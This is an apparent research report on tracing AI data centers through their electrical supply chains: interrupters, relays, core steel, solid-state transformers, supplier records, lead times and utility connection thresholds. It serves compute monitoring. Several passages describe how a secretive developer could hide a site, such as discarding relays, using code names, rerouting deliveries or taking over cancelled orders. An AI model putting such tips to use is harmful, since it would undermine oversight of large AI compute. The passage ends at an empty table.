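When a circuit breaker's contacts separate, current keeps flowing across the gap as an arc of hot, ionized gas. A vacuum interrupter leaves the current almost no gas to flow through. It is a sealed ceramic tube with one fixed contact and one on a moving rod. The rod passes through a metal bellows, which flexes without letting air in. *Progress of Vacuum Interrupter (VI) and Recent Technical Trends* (Komatsu, Saito and Furuhata, 2015) describes how the Japanese company Meidensha makes these interrupters, with an internal pressure of at most 10⁻⁴ pascals, a billionth of atmospheric pressure.

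The arc in a vacuum consists of metal vapor from the contacts. Spiral slots in the contacts create a magnetic field that pushes the arc outward and spreads it, so no single spot overheats. A 60-hertz current falls to zero 120 times a second, and at one of these moments the vapor disperses and the gap insulates again. According to ABB's *VACUUM INTERRUPTERS AND EMBEDDED POLES*, this takes a few milliseconds.

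Estimates of the number of vacuum interrupter makers differ, as they do for finished switchgear. MarketsandMarkets' *Vacuum Interrupter Market* says a few companies dominate and names ABB, Eaton, Siemens, Shaanxi Baoguang and Meidensha as the leaders. *Global Vacuum Interrupter Market Size, Manufacturers, Growth Analysis Industry Forecast to 2030* lists 17 makers, about seven of them Chinese.

The large makers sell interrupters to their rivals. ABB offers them to other equipment manufacturers, panel builders and contractors, and Siemens provides engineers to help buyers fit its interrupters into their own switchgear. Komatsu and colleagues reported that Meidensha's sales of interrupters without breakers were growing. A small switchgear company can therefore build its breakers around a much larger competitor's interrupter, so fewer companies probably make interrupters than make switchgear.

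It is still a huge market compared with what data centers need. A three-phase breaker has one interrupter per phase, so if each of the 68 distribution transformers at the 100 MW example site had its own breaker, the site would need 204 interrupters. Shaanxi Baoguang's *2024年年度报告* (2025), the annual report of China's largest maker, gives output of 1.25 million interrupters in 2024, a rate at which 204 would take less than an hour and a half to make. Baoguang's revenue from electrical equipment works out at no more than about 700 yuan ($100) per interrupter sold, so a switchgear maker could cheaply stockpile enough for several sites.

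Baoguang does not seem to be short of capacity either. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in a broker's note, *产品价格与成本暂承双侧压力，新产品与新业务贡献逐步释放*, that the company's profit fell by 43 percent in 2025 while its prices were under pressure. If one interrupter maker turned a buyer away, the buyer could probably find another.

With customer lists from several interrupter makers, a monitor could also find switchgear makers it had never heard of and ask them to report. The obscure switchgear companies that a secretive developer might turn to probably buy their interrupters rather than make them, so they would be on some interrupter maker's list. But Baoguang sells abroad partly through agents, so its list would be incomplete.

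### Following one interrupter to a data center

Suppose Baoguang exports an interrupter that ends up in an American data center. The table shows the records that each company along the way would plausibly keep.

| Company | What its records would show | Do they identify the data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupter maker | The production batch and the agent who bought it | No |
| Agent | The breaker maker who bought the batch | No |
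| Breaker maker | Which breaker contains the interrupter, and which switchgear builder bought the breaker | Rarely |
| Switchgear builder | Which line-up contains the breaker, with the project's drawings and a delivery address | Often |
| Electrical contractor | The building where its staff installed the line-up | Yes |

Once a breaker maker puts a batch of interrupters into stock, the interrupter maker can no longer trace them to the end user. Interrupters from the same batch may go into breakers for a hospital, a mine and a data center. Baoguang lists power companies, mines, smelters, chemical plants, factories and railways among the users of its interrupters, and mentions data centers only as a new market to develop. Eaton already lists data centers as a market for its interrupters, along with oil and gas, mining, utilities and the military.

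A monitor could restore the link by matching serial numbers from one company's records to the next, but it would need records from the first four companies. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of keeping usable records and sharing them, the monitor could complete the chain 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). The switchgear builder's records alone would give the same address 80 percent of the time. The interrupter maker's records therefore don't help the monitor find the site, because they are unnecessary if the builder cooperates and insufficient if it refuses.

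### Protective relays

A protective relay is a small computer that measures the current and voltage on a circuit and signals the breaker to open when there is a fault. Engineers program each relay for its circuit. A 2.5 MVA transformer on a 13.8 kV supply draws about 105 amperes at full load, so its relay might open the breaker after a delay at 150 amperes and immediately at 2,000. Anyone who could read these settings could roughly estimate the size of the load.

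ABB, Siemens, Schneider, Eaton and GE Vernova make relays as well as switchgear. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), an American company, specializes in relays and related controls, and many of its products go into cabinets that other companies build. Relay makers therefore supply their competitors' customers, and often the competitors themselves. Reliable public figures for relay makers' market shares are scarce, so it is unclear whether the relay market is more concentrated than the switchgear market.

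Relays have one advantage over interrupters for a monitor, because they run software and their makers sometimes deal with the user after the sale. Siemens, for example, licenses the functions of its SIPROTEC 5 relays individually. According to Siemens, a customer orders credits, called function points, into an account, enters a relay's serial number to generate a license file, then downloads the file and loads it onto the relay.

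Siemens can presumably tell from this which account licensed which relay, and when, but the account may belong to a switchgear builder or an engineering firm that works on many sites. According to Siemens, customers can also keep unconfigured relays as spares and license their functions late in a project. The serial number and license therefore identify the relay and the account holder, but the relay's location has to be recorded separately.

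According to SEL's *Security Support*, end users can sign up for monthly emails about security flaws if SEL recognizes their email domain as an end-user customer's. SEL must therefore have some record of its end users, but signing up is voluntary, and a company's email domain doesn't show which of its buildings have the relays.

Repairs might reveal more. SEL accepts relays for repair at any age and says that its relays average more than 400 years between unscheduled removals for any reason. If the average were exactly 400 years, a site with 100 relays would average 0.75 removals in three years, with about a 53 percent chance of at least one. If the owner sent a removed relay back, SEL would learn the sender's address and could perhaps read the settings. SEL recommends returning relays with their settings and diagnostic data intact, but it also advises customers to avoid settings that would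 reveal the location to the public. A developer hiding a site could throw the faulty relay away and install a spare.

A relay maker could probably give a monitor better leads than an interrupter maker could, especially about ordinary companies that register their equipment and use the repair service. These leads would be much less useful for finding a developer who took even modest precautions.

### Transformer core steel

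The magnetization of a transformer's steel core reverses with every cycle of the current, and each reversal wastes some energy as heat. Grain-oriented electrical steel reduces this loss. Steelmakers roll and heat an alloy of iron and silicon so that its crystals line up in the direction in which they magnetize most easily. Transformer makers then stack or wind thin sheets of the steel so that the magnetic field follows that direction. Thin sheets also limit the eddy currents that the changing field creates, since the loss from these currents rises with the square of the sheet's thickness.

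Amorphous steel has no crystals because its makers cool the molten alloy too quickly for them to form. This produces a ribbon about a tenth as thick as ordinary core steel. Amorphous cores waste less energy, but they can't carry as strong a magnetic field, so they have to be larger.

The United States appears to have only one producer of grain-oriented steel, Cleveland-Cliffs. The Defense Logistics Agency (2025), which buys supplies for the US military, announced that it would buy this steel from the company as the sole domestic source. *Cleveland-Cliffs wins US defense contract worth $400 million* (SteelOrbis, 2026) reports that the agency therefore awarded the contract without competition. The law firm Foley & Lardner also calls the company the only domestic producer. Cleveland-Cliffs is spending $200 million to expand production at its Butler Works, with $75 million from the Department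 of Energy.

But American transformer makers also use imported steel, according to Foley & Lardner, and some depend on imported cores, according to POWER Magazine. The large foreign steel producers include Nippon Steel and JFE in Japan, POSCO in South Korea, Baowu and Shougang in China, and thyssenkrupp in Germany. Imported transformers, which make up between a quarter and a half of US supply, arrive with their cores already inside. A monitor with full access to Cleveland-Cliffs' order book would therefore miss the imported steel, cores and transformers.

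A different efficiency rule might have moved the market to other steel suppliers. The Department of Energy's first draft would have pushed about 95 percent of the distribution transformer market to amorphous steel, according to Steel Market Update (2024). Under the final rule, about 75 percent can still use grain-oriented steel. Cleveland-Cliffs and the United Auto Workers union had lobbied for the change. The main American producer of amorphous steel is Metglas in South Carolina, owned by the Japanese company Proterial. China has several producers.

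A monitor would learn even less about destinations from steel sales than from interrupter sales. A coil of steel has no connection to a particular transformer until someone cuts it, and one coil can supply several cores. The quantities for a data center are also small. If each core took two tons, the example site's 68 transformers would need 136 tons. AIST's *The Defense Logistics Agency Makes US$400 Million Supply Agreement With Cleveland-Cliffs* (2026) puts the military contract alone at up to 53,000 tons over five years, so the site would need about 1.3 percent of one year's share of that maximum. Steel records might help a government estimate how many transformers the country could build in a year, but a hidden data center would not noticeably change them.

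### Solid-state transformers and 800-volt direct current

A new way of powering AI servers could eventually replace the distribution transformer and change which companies supply this equipment. *Answering the Call* (2026), by the power-chip maker Wolfspeed, compares the conventional design, in which power supplies in the rack produce direct current at 54 volts, with a design by Nvidia. Nvidia's design converts medium voltage to 800 volts of direct current in a single stage and sends it straight to the racks. A 130 kW rack draws about 2,400 amperes at 54 volts but only about 160 at 800 volts, so the higher voltage requires much less copper.

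The single stage can be a solid-state transformer. It uses power chips to turn the grid's 60-hertz current into one that alternates thousands of times a second, passes that through small transformers, and converts the result to direct current. The transformers can be small because the voltage across a coil is approximately

*V* = 4.44 *f N A B*,

where *f* is the frequency, *N* the number of turns, *A* the cross-section of the core and *B* the peak strength of the magnetic field in it. At 20,000 hertz instead of 60, the same voltage needs only 1/333 as much *N* × *A* if *B* stays the same. In practice *B* is usually lower at high frequencies, so the saving is smaller, but it is still large.

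No single chip can withstand the full medium voltage, so designers divide it among many modules. The solar equipment company Enphase uses 432 modules in a solid-state transformer that supplies up to 1.25 MW, according to TaiyangNews' *Enphase Develops AI Data Center SST*. A site with 100 MW of servers would need 80 of these units before any spares, compared with 51 conventional transformers in the worked example. It would need fewer if each unit were larger. The site's cooling equipment would probably still need an alternating-current supply.

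The change to 800 volts won't remove conventional transformers right away. Microchip's *How SSTs are Reshaping Data Center Infrastructure* describes an initial version in which one conventional transformer lowers 34.5 kV to a level such as 13.8 kV, a second lowers that to 480 volts, and a separate converter produces the 800 volts. Solid-state transformers come in later versions. According to the newsletter Data Center Richness, the first installations will probably put the conversion equipment in "sidecar" racks beside the servers, and full-scale production will probably be tied to Nvidia's Kyber racks in 2027.

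Many companies are developing solid-state transformers, but few have reported installing any in data centers.

| Developer | Plans or progress |
|---|---|
| Alderbuck Energy | Two units for the San Diego Supercomputer Center |
| Enphase | Demonstrations in late 2026, customer pilots in 2027, volume shipments in 2028 |
| Siemens and Reinhausen | Joint development of a unit for supplies of up to 36 kV |
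| Navitas and EPFL, a Swiss university | A 250 kW demonstrator that converts 3.3 kV to 800 volts |
| DG Matrix | Partnership with the energy storage company Skeleton to combine their products |
| Eaton, Hitachi Energy, Heron Power, Amperesand | Development of units for data centers |

The Enphase dates come from Electronic Design's *Scalable GaN-Based IQ Solid-State Transformer Architecture Eyes AI Data Centers*. Bayern Innovativ's *New Transformer for Data Centers* describes the Siemens partnership. Electronic Design's *Novel Solid-State Transformer Supports 800-V DC Power in AI Data Centers* covers the Swiss demonstrator. Transformer Technology's *DG Matrix, Skeleton Integrate Solid-State Transformers and Fast-Response Energy Storage* (2026) covers DG Matrix.

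No large commercial AI site appears to have been running on solid-state transformers by late 2026. In August 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) still described the installation of its two units as a future step. The units will take power from the university's 12 kV grid and supply 2 MW of computing. The center expects to be one of the first working AI data centers in the United States to demonstrate the design.

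Sales forecasts for solid-state transformers are modest too. D2P Magazine's *Strong Market Growth Expected for Solid-state Transformers for U.S. Data Centers* cites a MarketsandMarkets estimate that US data centers will spend $154 million on them in 2030, up from $40 million in 2025. The 2030 figure is about a quarter of 1 percent of the $65 billion that Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to spend on electrical equipment that year. MarketsandMarkets' estimate could be far too low if Nvidia's customers adopt the new design quickly.

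For now, the technology is increasing the number of suppliers. Start-ups and a solar company are competing with established firms such as Eaton and Siemens, and none of them needs a factory that can build conventional transformers. The number could fall later if only a few suppliers prove reliable or if Nvidia approves only a few for its systems.

The power chips might then become the shared component to watch. The Swiss demonstrator uses silicon carbide chips rated at up to 3,300 volts, which fewer companies make than ordinary power chips. But Enphase uses gallium nitride, so developers don't all depend on the same material. Silicon carbide chips also go into electric cars, solar equipment and trains, and a chip maker would lose track of them much as an interrupter maker loses track of interrupters.

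A finished solid-state transformer would be more informative to a monitor than a padmount transformer. Hospitals and warehouses have little use for a megawatt of direct current at 800 volts, so a monitor who saw an order for dozens of units would have far fewer innocent explanations to rule out. This advantage may fade, since Enphase hopes to sell the same technology in other high-power markets. A developer who wanted to stay hidden could also buy ordinary 480-volt transformers instead and convert the current to 800 volts inside the building, as the initial version of the design does.

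## What a supplier knows about where its equipment goes

The maker of a complete switchgear line-up or transformer is more likely to know where its product will go than the maker of a relay or a coil of steel. The equipment weighs several tons, someone has to deliver it, and it usually stays in one place for decades. But the maker's customer may not be the company that will use the building, and large buyers increasingly reserve equipment before they decide where it will go.

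### Who places the order

Several companies can stand between a manufacturer and the servers its equipment will power. According to Latitude Media's *The rise of Crusoe and its $600 million bet on AI infrastructure*, Crusoe, an AI data center developer, is building a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, reportedly for Oracle and OpenAI. Construction Digest reports that Rosendin, an electrical contractor, is working on Crusoe's sites in West Texas. An equipment order for such a campus could come from the user, the developer, the contractor or a distributor.

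MCE's *Success Story* describes a longer supply chain. A regional electrical contractor needed padmount transformers and medium-voltage switchgear for a data center campus that a technology company was building. The contractor went to Romanoff Industries, an MCE company, which passed the specifications to the manufacturer, Maddox. MCE doesn't name the technology company, and Maddox may not have known who it was. But Maddox must have learned a good deal about the site's design, because the buyer specified where the grounding points and lockboxes should go and how to shut down one section at a time.

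Even a manufacturer that knows a data center's address may not know whose computers are there. Compass Datacenters builds campuses for hyperscalers, and Digital Realty leases space to many customers, so the manufacturer may know only the landlord. The address and landlord are enough for a monitor who wants to find large sites and can investigate each one by other means, but adding up one AI developer's capacity also requires knowing the tenant.

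The contractor's records could be more useful to a monitor than the manufacturer's. Rosendin, a contractor, does just under $10 billion of work a year in the United States, and its president estimates that nearly 70 percent of the company's work is related to data centers. A monitor with access to Rosendin's job list would have the addresses of many data centers without tracing any equipment.

### From quotation to energizing

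The table shows what a manufacturer probably learns at each stage of an ordinary sale, both for switchgear built to order and for a padmount transformer that a distributor sells from stock. The entries are judgments based on how such sales usually work, since nobody seems to have surveyed manufacturers.

| Stage | Switchgear: site | Switchgear: end user | Switchgear: load | Stock padmount transformer |
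|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Often the city | Sometimes | An upper limit | Rating and quantity |
| Drawings | Usually | Often | An upper limit for each building or hall | Nothing new |
| Factory test | Nothing new | Often, if the owner's engineers attend | Nothing new | Nothing, because the test comes before the sale |
| Shipment | Yes, if it goes straight to the site | Nothing new | Nothing new | The distributor's warehouse |
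| Commissioning | Yes, if the maker sends staff | Usually the operator | Nothing new | Usually nothing |
| Warranty and service | Yes, if the maker does the work | Usually the operator | Actual load, with remote monitoring | The site, if someone makes a claim |

A manufacturer can't price a custom line-up without a one-line diagram, a simplified drawing that shows the breakers and the circuits they feed. The diagram gives the voltage and the current that each part must carry, which together set a limit on the load. For a three-phase supply,

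*S* = √3 × *V* × *I*,

where *S* is the apparent power, *V* the voltage and *I* the current. A 1,200-ampere main breaker can therefore carry about 72 MVA at 34.5 kV, or about 29 MVA at 13.8 kV. The real load may be much smaller, because breakers come in a few standard sizes. Many line-ups also have two main breakers, each able to take over from the other, and adding their ratings would double the estimate. The one-line diagram helps to avoid this mistake, but a sales total does not.

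Transformer orders give a rougher estimate. A maker that sells a site 68 transformers of 2.5 MVA each knows that together they can carry 170 MVA. If the site has one spare for every three it needs, the load is at most 127.5 MVA. The maker may not know whether the site has these spares, and if the buyer split the order between two makers, neither can estimate the load of the whole site.

After the buyer places the order, the manufacturer's engineers make detailed drawings of the cabinets and the buyer's engineers approve them. Labels on the cabinets often identify the building or hall that each breaker feeds. A careful buyer could use code names instead, which data center projects often have already. The buyer may also send engineers to watch the factory test, so the manufacturer may meet the operator's staff even if a contractor signed the order.

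The delivery address is probably the most useful single record a supplier has. A buyer could send the equipment to a storage yard and move it later, but this means hiring a crane and a truck twice and risking damage. The extra move would cost little compared with the AI chips, so it would not deter a developer who badly wanted to hide a site.

Before the operator energizes the switchgear, technicians test its breakers and relays on site. Manufacturers often send their own staff to do this, who learn exactly where the equipment is and may return for repairs. The manufacturer is likely to learn the actual load only through remote monitoring, and an operator worried about security can refuse to connect the equipment to an outside network.

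A distributor can sell a padmount transformer from stock without the manufacturer learning where it goes. But few distributors are likely to have dozens of identical 2.5 MVA units on hand, so a buyer who needs 68 will probably have to deal with a manufacturer. A 1 MW cluster needs only one. Anonymous purchases are therefore easiest for the smallest clusters, which are also the hardest to find in satellite images.

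### Supply agreements for sites not yet chosen

Large data center companies have begun to buy several years' worth of equipment at a time. Schneider Electric (2023) announced a $3 billion, five-year agreement with Compass for prefabricated data center modules. Siemens (2024) guaranteed Compass up to 1,500 medium-voltage units over five years. Each unit is a skid, a steel frame that carries switchgear and a transformer already joined. Switch (2025), another data center company, announced a $1.9 billion agreement with Schneider for prefabricated power modules and chillers.

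| Buyer and supplier | Announced | Commitment | Locations in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass and Schneider | November 2023 | $3 billion over five years | No delivery sites |
| Compass and Siemens | December 2024 | Up to 1,500 skids over five years | The first site, near Chicago |
| Switch and Schneider | November 2025 | $1.9 billion in two phases | Switch's five US campuses, with no division among them |

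Data Center Frontier's *Schneider Electric's $2.3 Billion in AI Power and Cooling Deals Sends Message* (2025) explains that Schneider sets aside production lines and inventory for Switch, which in return forecasts how much it will buy. Digital Realty signed a similar $373 million agreement at the same time. Data Center Frontier expects large buyers to purchase this way for whole construction programs instead of project by project.

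A monitor may then learn very little about location from the contract itself. Siemens describes the design of its Compass skids as "fungible", meaning that any unit can go to any site. According to Siemens' *Rewiring the Rules of Medium Voltage*, each skid has one transformer. Assuming these are 2.5 MVA units, the full 1,500 skids would be enough for 22 to 29 sites like the 100 MW example. An average year's 300 skids could supply one site with 440 to 590 MW of servers or about five sites with 100 MW each. A monitor who saw only the annual quantity couldn't tell these two cases apart.

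Yet the supplier may learn more about the customer than it would from separate orders. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says that hyperscalers increasingly expect suppliers to take part early in data center design. It recommends that suppliers assign a team to each hyperscaler from the first technical discussions through delivery, commissioning and service. Siemens has also offered its own technicians to help install and commission the skids on all the Compass projects. A few account managers and service planners could know the location of nearly every skid, even though the original agreement identified only one site.

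So a monitor should ask for delivery and commissioning records, which give an address, as well as the contracts. The records for the Compass agreement would tell it about many sites from one supplier. Three hundred skids a year equals 19 percent of Wood Mackenzie's modeled figure for padmount transformers at US hyperscale sites in 2025, although the agreement guarantees "up to" 1,500 units and Compass may take fewer.

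Data Center Frontier expects these agreements to mean longer waits and higher prices for smaller operators, as suppliers reserve production lines for their largest customers. A secret developer could avoid the wait by signing an agreement too, but this would give a large supplier a detailed forecast of its needs, so the developer would more likely turn to a smaller manufacturer.

### Equipment that goes to another factory first

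Prefabrication can put an integrator between the manufacturer and the site. The integrator buys switchgear, transformers and other parts, assembles them in its factory and ships a finished module. The switchgear maker may then know only the address of the integrator's factory, much as an interrupter maker knows only which breaker maker bought its parts.

Whether a supplier knows where its equipment goes depends on who assembles the module. When Schneider announced its 2023 agreement, it had already delivered about 150 modules to Compass from its plant in West Chester, Ohio, and it planned to use a second plant in Red Oak, Texas. Schneider is both manufacturer and integrator for any of its own switchgear in those modules, so there is no break in the records. But a company that sold parts to the West Chester plant would have no reason to know which Compass campus received them.

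Crown Technical Systems' *Medium voltage switchgear and control e-house* advertises another version, a complete switchgear building for supplies of 4.16 to 38 kV that arrives tested and ready to energize. Crown says its product cuts commissioning time by 25 percent. Less work at the site saves the buyer money, but it also means that fewer of the supplier's employees see the site, or that they spend less time there.

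The integrator can be a useful source for a monitor because it knows what each module contains and where the module went. One integrator's delivery list could replace the records of a dozen parts makers. If the integrator doesn't report, a monitor who added up the parts makers' deliveries by address might mistake an assembly plant in Ohio for one of the largest data centers in the country.

Some factories now build the entire data center. Crusoe (2026) announced a plant in Brighton, Colorado, for modules that combine power equipment, cooling and racks. They range from a few hundred kilowatts to groups of tens or hundreds of megawatts, and Crusoe says it can deliver them in as little as three months. It expected the plant to finish its first modules in the third quarter of 2026. The modules may not include the transformer that connects them to a medium-voltage supply, so someone might still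 have to order one for the site. Modules can also be moved by truck after delivery, and a delivery record would then show only the first location.

### Crusoe's own switchgear

Some developers make part of their electrical equipment themselves. Crusoe does so because of long waits for outside equipment. In 2024 its president, Cully Cavness, said that switchgear from an outside manufacturer could take "80-plus weeks" and determine when a data center opened, according to News 9's *Crusoe Energy Systems Expanding Tulsa Facility*. By June 2026, Crusoe (2026) was making "long-lead electrical components" at plants in Colorado, Oklahoma and Louisiana and had contracts for 4.9 gigawatts of AI infrastructure.

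If a developer makes its own switchgear, a monitor that relies on suppliers would have to rely on the company it is trying to check. Outside manufacturers would still sell breakers, relays and other parts to the developer's factory, but they would be in the same position as the parts makers who sell to an integrator.

The Crusoe case is less of a problem for medium-voltage equipment than it first appears. A Crusoe job advertisement describes assembling and testing low-voltage switchgear, but there is little public evidence that the company makes its own medium-voltage switchgear, and none that it makes distribution transformers. If it buys 2.5 MVA transformers and the 4.9 gigawatts is the total load, its contracts will require about 2,100 of them, not counting spares. That is more than Wood Mackenzie's figure for all US hyperscale sites in 2025, though Crusoe's purchases will be spread over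 several years.

Crusoe isn't trying to hide its largest sites either, and has announced the customers for two of its campuses in Abilene, a 1.2 GW one for Oracle and a 900 MW one for Microsoft. In-house manufacture would matter more if a government built a switchgear workshop for secret sites. Any state that could obtain the chips seems well able to assemble low-voltage cabinets from purchased parts, and the Tulsa plant suggests this doesn't take a huge workforce.

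### How early an order appears

The long waits that led Crusoe to make its own equipment also affect how much warning a monitor gets from an order. McKinsey reports that lead times in North America can reach 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear and 50 weeks for transformers. Wood Mackenzie's mid-2025 averages were lower, at 44 weeks for switchgear and 46 weeks for three-phase padmount transformers. Giga Energy, a vendor, puts the wait for the padmounts that data centers need at more than 40 weeks.

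Wood Mackenzie's 2026 report gives a longer range of 18 to 36 months, but trade publications disagree about what it means. T&D World's *Data Centers Project to Pump $65B into Electrical Equipment Market Despite Challenges* says lead times have grown by that much, while E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* says they have grown to that length. The E&E News version is more plausible, because adding 18 months to the 2025 average for switchgear would give about 122 weeks, far above McKinsey's maximum. The upper end probably describes large power transformers. A Wood Mackenzie analyst told Channel Dive that waits for these have reached three years.

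Waits can also be much shorter. According to MCE, the transformers and switchgear were due to ship less than 60 days after the purchase order. MCE was advertising its own service, and the buyer and supplier may have settled the design beforehand, but the case shows that a monitor can't count on getting as much notice as the average lead time.

How useful the notice is also depends on how long the building takes, since satellites can detect construction once it starts. Siemens says Compass can deliver a large data center in as few as nine months. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) puts the usual construction time at about two years. The table assumes the equipment arrives 12 weeks before the site opens.

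| Equipment and lead time | Order compared with start of a nine-month build | Order compared with start of a two-year build |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear, 80 weeks | 53 weeks before | 12 weeks after |
| Transformers, 50 weeks | 23 weeks before | 42 weeks after |
| Switchgear, 44 weeks | 17 weeks before | 48 weeks after |
| Quick delivery, 60 days | 18 weeks after | 83 weeks after |

An order for medium-voltage equipment therefore gives more warning than a satellite image mainly when the building goes up quickly. For a two-year project, a buyer could wait to order until after construction began, although a cautious one would order earlier. When a developer equips an existing building, there may be no new construction to see, so even 60 days' notice could be valuable.

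The warning that early orders give may also become shorter. In a survey from the second quarter of 2026, Linesight's *Supply chain* found that lead times were still long, but that more than 80 percent of suppliers of long-lead equipment were investing in new or larger facilities. If those facilities open as planned and demand slows, buyers will have less reason to order early.

### Orders for projects that may never exist

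The shortage that gives a monitor early warning also leads companies to order equipment they may not use. Global Data Center Hub reports that developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval. Its example is Chevron, which ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed an agreement to supply Microsoft with electricity from them. A monitor who saw the turbine order could have inferred that Chevron was planning a power plant, but perhaps not that the plant would serve Microsoft.

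Companies are discussing far more data center projects than they will probably build. According to T&D World, Wood Mackenzie counted about 600 gigawatts of US projects still looking for power and 183 gigawatts with signed construction or electricity supply agreements. Wood Mackenzie expects data center capacity to grow by 86 gigawatts by 2030. The projects with agreements alone total more than twice that, though some may open after 2030. It is unclear how many of these projects have ordered switchgear or transformers.

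Suppose buyers need 100 switchgear line-ups, place duplicate orders for 30 of them with a second manufacturer, and order 20 more for projects they later abandon. The manufacturers would have 150 orders, so a monitor with access to every order would overestimate demand by half. The monitor could correct this by counting only deliveries, but it would then lose most of the early warning that orders provide.

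Cancelled orders can also help a developer who is trying to avoid notice. Giga Energy says that buyers who start too late end up looking for someone else's cancelled order. A developer who takes over such an order gets the equipment sooner, and most of the manufacturer's drawings and correspondence may be under the first customer's name. The delivery address would still have to change, so a monitor might look closely at orders that change hands shortly before shipment.

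Some orders are more likely than others to come from real projects. A Wood Mackenzie analyst told T&D World that manufacturers have demanded 20 percent more from customers with year-old orders to keep to the delivery schedule, and that hyperscalers are willing to pay. A buyer who accepts such an increase probably has a real project and a date to meet. Deposits and approved drawings would be similar evidence. Channel Dive reports that some manufacturers told the same analyst they worry the boom won't last, which gives them their own reason to look for such evidence.

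### What Hubbell's sales figures reveal

The public sees much less of this information than the manufacturers do. Hubbell, an American maker of electrical equipment, held a call with investors on October 27, 2026. Penrod (2026) reports in *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* that the company's sales to data centers had risen more than 80 percent in a year. Sales in its Electrical Solutions segment rose 22 percent, excluding a company Hubbell had acquired. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hubbell Q3 2026* (2026) gives the segment's total sales for the quarter as $844.7 million, up 51 percent with the acquisition included.

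These figures give a rough upper limit on Hubbell's data center sales. The segment's sales rose 51 percent to $844.7 million, from about $559 million a year earlier, and 22 percent of the earlier figure is $123 million. If data centers accounted for all of that $123 million increase and their purchases rose 80 percent, they would have bought about $154 million of equipment in the earlier quarter and about $277 million in the latest one.

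The true figure is probably lower, because Penrod reports that demand from light industry and other nonresidential customers was also strong. The estimate assumes that the data center figure belongs entirely to this segment and leaves out the acquired company's sales. It also measures money rather than equipment, so if Hubbell's prices had gone up by 20 percent, an 80 percent rise in sales would mean only 50 percent more equipment.

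A monitor trying to follow total demand could use several manufacturers' quarterly reports, which are free, to see whether data center construction was speeding up or slowing down, and perhaps whether Wood Mackenzie's forecast was roughly on course. The reports could not show how many sites the $277 million went to. A hidden site that bought $5 million of equipment from Hubbell would account for less than 2 percent of that total, too little for anyone to notice.

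Investors have no particular reason to ask for the addresses where equipment ends up, which customers have good reason to keep private. Hubbell also sells through distributors, so even its internal records may list only a warehouse as the destination for some products.

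## Which data centers need a large transformer at all

Monitoring only the grid connection works if the data centers worth finding have a large transformer there. A site needs one only if it draws more power than the local utility will deliver at medium voltage, and a site that generates its own electricity may not need one even then.

### How much power a medium-voltage circuit can carry

Heat limits the current in a cable, so the voltage largely determines how much power one circuit can deliver. By the three-phase formula given earlier, a 600-ampere circuit at 34.5 kV carries

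√3 × 34.5 kV × 600 A ≈ 36 MVA.

A 10 MW site needs about 11 MVA, allowing 10 percent for the difference between real and apparent power. That is roughly 460 amperes at 13.8 kV, which a single medium-voltage circuit can supply.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) puts the design load of a site with 100,000 H100s at about 131 MW, close to the earlier estimate of 130 MW. The servers account for 106 MW of that at their maximum draw, and the rest is cooling, other overhead and a 5 percent margin. The table uses the 131 MW figure and a power factor of 0.95 to convert each circuit's capacity into H100s.

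| One circuit | Apparent power | H100s it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 kV, 600 amperes | 14 MVA | 10,000 |
| 13.8 kV, 1,200 amperes | 29 MVA | 21,000 |
| 34.5 kV, 600 amperes | 36 MVA | 26,000 |
| 138 kV, 600 amperes | 143 MVA | 104,000 |
| 230 kV, 600 amperes | 239 MVA | 173,000 |

Distance matters too. The voltage lost along a line is proportional to the current, so for a given load the percentage lost is inversely proportional to the square of the supply voltage. A 34.5 kV line can therefore deliver the same power about six times as far as a 13.8 kV line with similar conductors.

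A site can also take power over several circuits. The 126 MVA in the worked example would need four circuits at 34.5 kV and 600 amperes each, which is practical if the utility's substation is nearby. The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of servers, the most of any site known to Epoch AI, and would need about 40. Bringing a transmission line to the site makes more sense long before it needs that many circuits.

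### What utilities will connect at medium voltage

Utilities usually limit medium-voltage loads to well below what the cables could carry, because other customers share the same substations. Dominion Energy's *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (2026), which apply in Virginia, call for considering a transmission connection for any load over 20 MW. Dominion normally requires at least 20 MW for a connection at 115 or 138 kV and 30 MW at 230 kV. It allows smaller loads onto these lines only after a study shows that the medium-voltage alternatives are clearly worse. According to Duke Energy's *Partnering In The Process*, the company generally considers transmission service above 15 MW. The research group RMI gives 20 MW as the typical dividing line in *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*.

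Other utilities have stricter limits. SMUD's *Primary Services* (2024) requires a dedicated or customer-owned substation for loads above 5 MVA on the 12 kV system in Sacramento, California. TNB, Malaysia's main utility, sets minimum voltages in its *Planning and Design Criteria*. 11 kV is enough for loads below 5 MVA, and 33 kV is enough for loads up to 25 MVA. Loads between 25 and 100 MVA need 132 or 275 kV, and loads of 100 MVA or more need 275 kV.

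| Utility | Load above which it requires or considers a higher-voltage supply | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| SMUD, on its 12 kV system | 5 MVA | 4,000 |
| Duke Energy | 15 MW | 11,000 |
| TNB | 25 MVA | 18,000 |
| Dominion Energy | 20 to 30 MW | 15,000 to 23,000 |

Above these limits, the large transformer may still belong to the utility. Dominion Energy's *2025 Dominion Local Plan Submission of the Supplemental Projects* lists requests from its distribution arm for 13 new substations to serve data centers in one part of Virginia. The substations would supply more than 1,700 MW in total by 2029, an average of about 130 MW each. Substations that size need large transformers, but the utility would presumably buy them. A manufacturer's sales records would then list Dominion as the customer, and a monitor would have to ask Dominion which data centers each substation supplies.

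A site can also have its own substation without a transformer that the industry would call large. SMUD limits customers on its 69 kV system to 50 MVA per site and 25 MVA per transformer. According to the American Public Power Association, a utility official told state lawmakers that customers in Santa Clara, California, that typically use 50 to 100 MW connect at 60 kV and pay for dedicated substations. A reporting rule that covered only transformers of 100 MVA and up would miss every SMUD customer at 69 kV and probably many of those in Santa Clara, though satellite images could still show their substations.

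### Which clusters the grid connection reveals

Together, these rules suggest a rough scale. Local conditions will move many sites up or down a row.

| Peak load | Approximate number of H100s | Usual connection | What a monitor could see |
|---|---|---|---|
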